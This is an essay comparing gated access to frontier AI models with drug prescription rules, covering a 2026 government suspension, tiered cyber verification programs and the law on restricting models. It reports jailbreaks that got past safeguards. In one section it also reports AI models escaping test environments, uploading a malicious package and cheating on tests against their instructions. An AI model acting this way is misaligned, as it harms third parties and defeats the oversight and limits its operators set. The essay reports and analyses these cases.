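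Anthropic said the letter did not specifically explain the security concern, so outsiders had to reconstruct the case for it. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the lawyer Loveless, gives the most favorable reading. Export controls have long covered software and technical knowledge as well as goods, and a powerful AI model is the kind of dual-use product they exist to govern. If officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access at once and argue about the technical merits later.

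Officials also had reasons to be nervous. Anthropic itself had been warning Washington about Mythos since April, and David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of technology and science advisers, said there was "some truth" in the warning. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official, quoted by Axios, who said the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release and failed to persuade it.

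Caution of this kind is easiest to defend when a mistake would be irreversible and a delay does little harm. Emergency scheduling of drugs rests on similar reasoning, but the DEA has to give 30 days' notice and its order expires, whereas the June directive took effect immediately. The directive's legal basis was also shaky. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the government had in May 2025 rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the export control list, and no single body of law squarely supports the directive.

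On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline, so for a few days the only version available was Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. That makes some sense under gated access, because Anthropic knew who was using it.

The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI did this at the government's request, although the company judged that the model did not cross its own risk threshold. This went further than drug regulation, because the government approved individual customers, whereas the FDA decides which drugs to approve and lets doctors decide which patients get them.

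OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the company did not see the arrangement as sustainable, according to Quartz (2026).

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic agreed to give the government expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. If Anthropic and Stamos were right that anyone could have found the flaws with another model, the shutdown, which lasted more than two weeks, provided very little protection.

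### Licensing without a license

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on the administration's AI Action Plan, compared the episode with drug regulation. In *Leviathan Waking*, Ball (2026) asks readers to imagine a United States with a large pharmaceutical industry and no FDA, where officials boast that they would never license drugs. In this scenario, one developer then warns about something it has made. The comparison fits well because the administration had promised a voluntary system and had no established procedure to use once it became alarmed.

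The Foundation for American Innovation's post *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto licensing regime that companies could not really refuse. Ball left the foundation to build a policy team at OpenAI (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*), so he has an interest in how these rules turn out.

*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), from the Cato Institute, similarly called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and judged it worse than formal licensing, because a company can neither trace how officials reached a decision nor dispute it. That judgment carries some weight because the Cato Institute would abolish the FDA's power to require prescriptions. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, likewise complained that appointees were deciding company by company, with no law or oversight.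 After the controls ended, Fortune (2026) observed that the country still had what amounted to a licensing regime.

These objections are mostly about procedure, and few are to the idea of a public gatekeeper. Even after losing its product, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. The critics have much the stronger case on procedure. A company whose drug the DEA wants to schedule can at least find out which agency made the medical evaluation and what test it applied.

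### The Cyber Verification Program

During the summer, Anthropic looked for ways to spread the benefits of Mythos without giving users direct access to the model. From August 21, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code through a product called Claude Security. They received a list of flaws and suggested fixes but could not give the model other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that most of the danger comes from direct access, which lets a user try to steer the model toward an attack.

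Anthropic introduced separate rules for direct access on October 6, when it merged Glasswing with a smaller verification scheme for its other models. Its *Cyber Verification Program* is the most detailed system of tiered access that any AI company has described here. The program has three tiers, each covering the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
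|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Firms and in-house teams whose main work is authorized attack testing | Organizations authorized to test systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
| What it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, finding and confirming flaws | Authorized break-in tests, development of attack tools and exploits | Attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
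| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also outside credentials, such as accreditation or certified staff | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of work the Red Team tier blocks |
| Approved users | No default limit for organizations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

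An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For the Red Team tier, a testing firm might show accreditation from a body such as CREST, or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. These outside bodies make the vetting a little more independent than if the company did it alone. Organizations must also attest to their own security measures, including background checks on staff for the two higher tiers, though the reliability of an attestation depends on the organization making it.

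Every tier still prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The program relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards. An approved user who asks about dangerous biology is subject to the same filter as everyone else, much as a prescription for one condition doesn't entitle a patient to a drug for another. Life scientists have a separate verification program.

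Anthropic requires participants in the program to let it retain their data to watch for misuse, and by default its staff may review activity that automated systems flag. It had already imposed 30-day retention on Fable users in June. Organizations with an exemption can use the program internally with no retention, and Anthropic plans to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control. That option is useful because logs of security work can describe vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed yet, which would make the logs valuable to attackers.

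Several rules aim to prevent diversion. Approval covers only an organization's internal work, and a security firm needs separate permission to serve clients. Those clients may receive finished results but may not prompt the model themselves. In the two higher tiers, only members of the team named in the application can have access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees violations. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, which helps both honest applicants who left out a document and impostors who keep trying.

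Access to the newest models has since become more restricted. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that model is available only to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Anthropic had split Fable and Mythos on the assumption that a good enough filter could make the public version safe. The pause suggests that the company is no longer confident of this for its next models.

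### Flaws found and flaws fixed

In the first month or so, about 50 Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. By October, the count of verified flaws that partners had found between April and July had reached at least 129,000, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found 5,500 more. More than 33,000 have been rated critical or high so far, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Those figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

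Repairs went much more slowly, at least in open-source software, where Anthropic published each step. As of May 22:

- Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects, and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.
- Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 as real, and 1,094 as high or critical.
- Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to the people who maintain the software, who had fixed 75.

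Maintainers had repaired about 14 percent of the serious flaws they knew about. Part of the gap arose because many reports were only weeks old and some fixes go out without an announcement. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Attackers can still exploit a discovered flaw until someone writes a repair and users install it. The much larger October totals also count flaws found rather than repaired.

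These numbers show that a strong model is useful to defenders, which hardly anyone disputed, but they don't measure what the restriction achieved. The case for keeping the model from everybody else depends on how many attacks the restriction prevented, and on whether defenders would have fixed more or fewer flaws under a general release. There is some evidence that they would have fixed more. Companies using the publicly available Opus 4.7 repaired over 2,100 flaws in their own code within three weeks. But those may have been easier flaws, and owners can fix their own code faster than volunteers can. A fair test would compare similar software with and without early access, and track the attacks on both.

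### Diverted access

Outsiders seem to have gotten into even the smallest restricted-access program. Days after the April launch, press accounts said that an unauthorized group had gained access to Mythos, according to a headline that VKTR carried. Many partners had begun using the model several weeks before the announcement, so if the group had been malicious, defenders would have had a head start of only weeks. A program with around 50 organizations can also involve very many employees and contractors, any of whom could let someone else in.

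By autumn, people were reselling access to AI models more generally. On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Some attackers were using cheap open models, and others were using illicitly resold model access. The agency considered the attacks faster and cheaper than before but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would stop nearly all of them. Its warning doesn't establish that any of the resold access came from a gated program rather than an ordinary account.

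Resale is the closest thing in AI to a patient selling tablets, except that the company can see how a resold account is used and close it. That works only if someone watches the logs closely, and the DEA didn't monitor Florida's pill mills closely enough.

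## Where does the comparison with drugs fail?

Once someone has copied a model, the company can't cut off access to it as it could with a resold account. Drug regulators have never had to deal with anything like this, and it is the main reason to doubt that prescription-style controls would work for AI.

### Copying

A drug is used up when someone takes it. When a patient sells a bottle of oxycodone, the buyers soon need more, which gives the police another chance to stop them. Model weights never run out, so one stolen or published copy can serve any number of people, with its safeguards removed and nobody monitoring its use. Releasing the weights of a dangerous model therefore creates a risk that *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes as "persistent and irreversible".

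This has already happened with hacking. On August 14 the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. During this short gated access program, only selected security partners could use the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

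*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic, which published the paper, competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI had also met little resistance from earlier open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers tried again.

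How long an attacker has to wait for such a model depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, gave the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, a score of 160 on a cybersecurity index. GPT-5.4, released in March, scored 157, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April, scored 165, so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. In July, AISI used different tests and estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

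The lag in general ability looks shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3. The measured lag depends a good deal on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

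Distillation may help the followers keep up. On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competing products. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

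If the official is right, restricting access also slows competitors, because outsiders have few answers to copy when a model has few users. But Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 by having it practice security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios, and a developer can do that without access to anyone else's model. The White House argued in an April memorandum that distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of an earlier GLM model. Stopping distillation would probably lengthen competitors' lag without making it permanent.

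### Buying time

Most proponents of gated access accept that the capability will spread. They argue that a gate delays the spread, and that defenders can use the delay to make the capability less dangerous. Whether this works depends on how long the delay lasts compared with how long repairs take.

Suppose defenders get a gated model today and attackers get an equally good open-weight model in six months. If defenders find 100 serious flaws a month until then, and each repair takes four months, they will have fixed the 200 flaws they found in the first two months before attackers can look for them. The other 400 will still be open when the open-weight model arrives, and defenders will finish fixing the last of them four months later.

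If each repair takes nine months, defenders will have fixed none of the 600 flaws by the time attackers get the model. Even a flaw found on the first day will stay open for three more months.

The gate still helps in the slow case. If everyone had received the model on the same day, that first flaw would have been exposed for nine months instead of three. But three months is enough for an attacker who needs only a week to find and use a flaw, so the gate delays that attack by six months without preventing it.

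Nobody has measured the average repair time for flaws found by AI across all software. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that users are also exposed while they wait for an update. Mozilla publishes the code of a Firefox security fix before the update reaches users, and GLM-5.3 could work backward from the fix to an attack for about $1,000. The experiment succeeded against six Firefox releases, even though Mozilla repairs flaws unusually quickly.

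Flaws aren't running out either. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described an exponential rise in reported vulnerabilities after a wave of critical ones in October, and expected the rise to take a long time to level off.

Defenders can renew their lead with each generation of models. By October the best closed models scored 171 on the index where GLM-5.3 scored 160. A newer model helps defenders find flaws that an older one would miss, but it doesn't protect software that nobody has repaired, and an attacker refused access to Mythos can still turn to GLM-5.3, much as OxyContin users turned to heroin. Gated access therefore makes most sense where defenders can finish the repairs within months. It makes less sense for equipment that owners rarely update, and biology is harder still, because nobody can distribute immunity to a new virus the way they distribute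 a software update.

### A model's many uses

The FDA approves a drug for a short list of conditions, but nobody could write such a list for a general-purpose model. Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) compares AI models to computers and pens, whose makers can't guarantee that nobody will use them for harm. If approval had to cover the whole model, a student wanting help with an essay would need the same clearance as a professional hacker.

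The usual reply is to restrict access to the dangerous capability and leave the rest of the model open. Shevlane gives an early example from Google's cloud image service, whose face recognition feature covered only a set list of celebrities and was available only to customers Google approved. Anthropic's verification program for cybersecurity works on the same principle.

That answers most of the objection, but much of the skill needed to find a security flaw is also used in ordinary programming. A filter strict enough to stop attackers will therefore also hinder people fixing their own code, as Fable 5's new classifier did in July.

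Howard would rather regulate what people do with AI, by holding users liable for harm, requiring disclosure when someone connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure, and securing the equipment an attacker would need, such as benchtop DNA printers. These measures are worth having whether or not access to AI is restricted. But liability deters only people whom the authorities can find, and they may not be able to find a hacker in another country.

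### A gatekeeper that sells

A doctor has a license, owes the patient a duty of care, and normally earns nothing from the pharmacy's sale. Anthropic and OpenAI vet their customers and also sell to them, a combination of roles that Florida's pill mills exploited.

An AI company has some reason to be strict about access, because a disaster caused by one approved user could cost it far more than that user pays. But it could also refuse people for bad reasons, such as to keep a tool away from a competitor, and outsiders would have trouble telling which refusals were justified.

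Access restrictions may not apply to an AI company's own staff. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that AI companies have often run models internally without safeguards.

Howard's larger objection is that restricting access concentrates power. Anyone with the full model can do far more than someone who reaches it through a restricted service. The full model also helps its owner build the next one, so the advantage grows. Outsiders who want to keep up have to spend heavily, steal the weights, or get into the companies and government departments that control access. Howard thinks licensing would make this worse because established companies could capture the licensing board, which might then become the most powerful group in the world.

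Shevlane answers that structured access need not centralize power in technology companies, because governments could regulate access decisions or other bodies could make them. Shevlane is more convincing on who chooses the users. But public rules on outside access would still leave a company free to use the full model itself, which was half of Howard's complaint. Government control over access can also concentrate power, as it did in June when the administration approved OpenAI's customers one by one.

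Howard's claim that nobody can stop models from spreading is also in tension with the claim that restrictions would give a few groups lasting dominance. If models do spread, that dominance lasts only until others get them, unless a lead of some months can become permanent, perhaps because AI speeds up AI research. That is possible, but it is a much more specific worry than companies having too much power.

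Z.ai used a similar argument to promote GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported its view that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, rather than a few closed-model companies controlling them. Z.ai had a product to launch, but a real case supports its argument. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used an earlier GLM model to help defend itself during a break-in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

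### Harm to other people

Prescription rules mostly protect the person who takes the medicine. That person usually has good reason to follow advice and to be honest, since lying to a doctor risks getting the wrong treatment. When someone misuses AI, the victims are mostly other people, and an attacker who lies to an AI company may get exactly what they wanted, so the company has to check the applicant's story. Explosives licensing is a closer comparison, because the seller also has to worry about what the buyer might do to strangers.

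The contrast with drugs is only partial. Rules against diverting prescription drugs also protect people other than the patient, and doctors limit antibiotic use partly because overuse breeds resistant bacteria that can infect anyone.

The difference also removes one of the main objections to prescriptions, that adults should be free to take risks with their own bodies. Nobody can claim a similar freedom to take risks with other people's computers or health. But access also benefits people other than the user. If a company wrongly denies access to a hospital's security team, much of the harm falls on patients, who had no say in the application.

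### The model's own conduct

Vetting users assumes that the danger comes from the user. In 2026 several AI models broke into real computer systems during tests, though the testers did not want them to. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes the July "Hugging Face incident", in which one model found previously unknown flaws, escaped from its test environment and entered another company's live network.

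Anthropic then disclosed four incidents of its own and examined them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt to hide the behavior, but judged it misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

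Open-weight models can also misbehave. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reported that the model violated its instructions in some tests run by the security company Irregular. The people running these tests would have passed any reasonable identity check.

Drug law deals with dangers in the product through approval, a separate decision from prescription status. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern AI, called for something similar on a podcast on October 6. According to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), Hinton said that a company can't sell a new drug until it has convinced the FDA, which takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and that AI companies should face at least that kind of requirement. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) adds that Hinton wants an independent assessment, so that developers no longer judge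 their own products.

Approval addresses the right problem, but approval before sale would not by itself have prevented these incidents, because they happened in testing. The FDA's oversight starts earlier. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of how the United States could restrict dangerous AI, describes how the agency follows a drug from laboratory research through clinical trials to monitoring after release. The paper also borrows an idea from nuclear licensing, which requires features that prevent accidents. For AI, these might include keeping a system physically disconnected from other networks.

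In an open letter in October, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than 400 colleagues called for developers to cut hacking-capable models off from the internet by default, according to *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* (Kervin, 2026). The letter also called for an international regulator and for companies to make breaches public, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026).

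An international body would matter because no national regulator can withhold approval from a model that people download from abroad. As of August, the US government's voluntary reviews did not cover open models, according to The Next Web.

### Free speech

Americans have no constitutional right to sell oxycodone, but the First Amendment may protect their right to publish an AI model. The question arises only when the law requires a company to restrict its model, because the First Amendment limits the government and leaves companies free to restrict their own products.

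Mark and Scher expect that if courts treat AI models or their outputs as speech, judges will regard a licensing system for releasing weights or offering API access as an administrative prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Courts can accept such a system if it has clear standards, reaches decisions promptly, allows judicial review and makes the government justify any refusal. The June directive against Fable and Mythos would have had difficulty meeting the requirement for clear standards if its reasons were as vague as Anthropic reported.

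The restriction may not affect speech. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a license to export encryption software, and won protection for source code, which programmers use to read and discuss programs. The appeals court didn't extend that protection to object code, which only gives instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher think model weights are more like object code, because people don't use trillions of numbers to explain ideas to each other. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training. The Bernstein ruling isn't binding nationally, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

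Critics have a good response, which Mark and Scher set out themselves. A language model's function is to produce language, so a court may not be able to separate what the model does from what it expresses. Safety tests also examine text, and training a model to pass them could change its answers on unrelated subjects. A court that accepted this argument might treat the rules as restrictions on content. The government would then have to show that the rules were narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds.

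Mark and Scher, who favor restrictions on dangerous models, think it could succeed here. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching law and conflict resolution to two designated terrorist organizations, without proof that either planned an imminent attack on the United States. A rule against helping people build biological weapons would fit that precedent fairly well, but some judges might find a rule based on fear of losing control of AI too speculative.

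Restricting access to specific capabilities may be harder to defend in court than restricting access to whole models. A rule that covers only questions about virology affects far less speech, but it also looks much more like a restriction on content.
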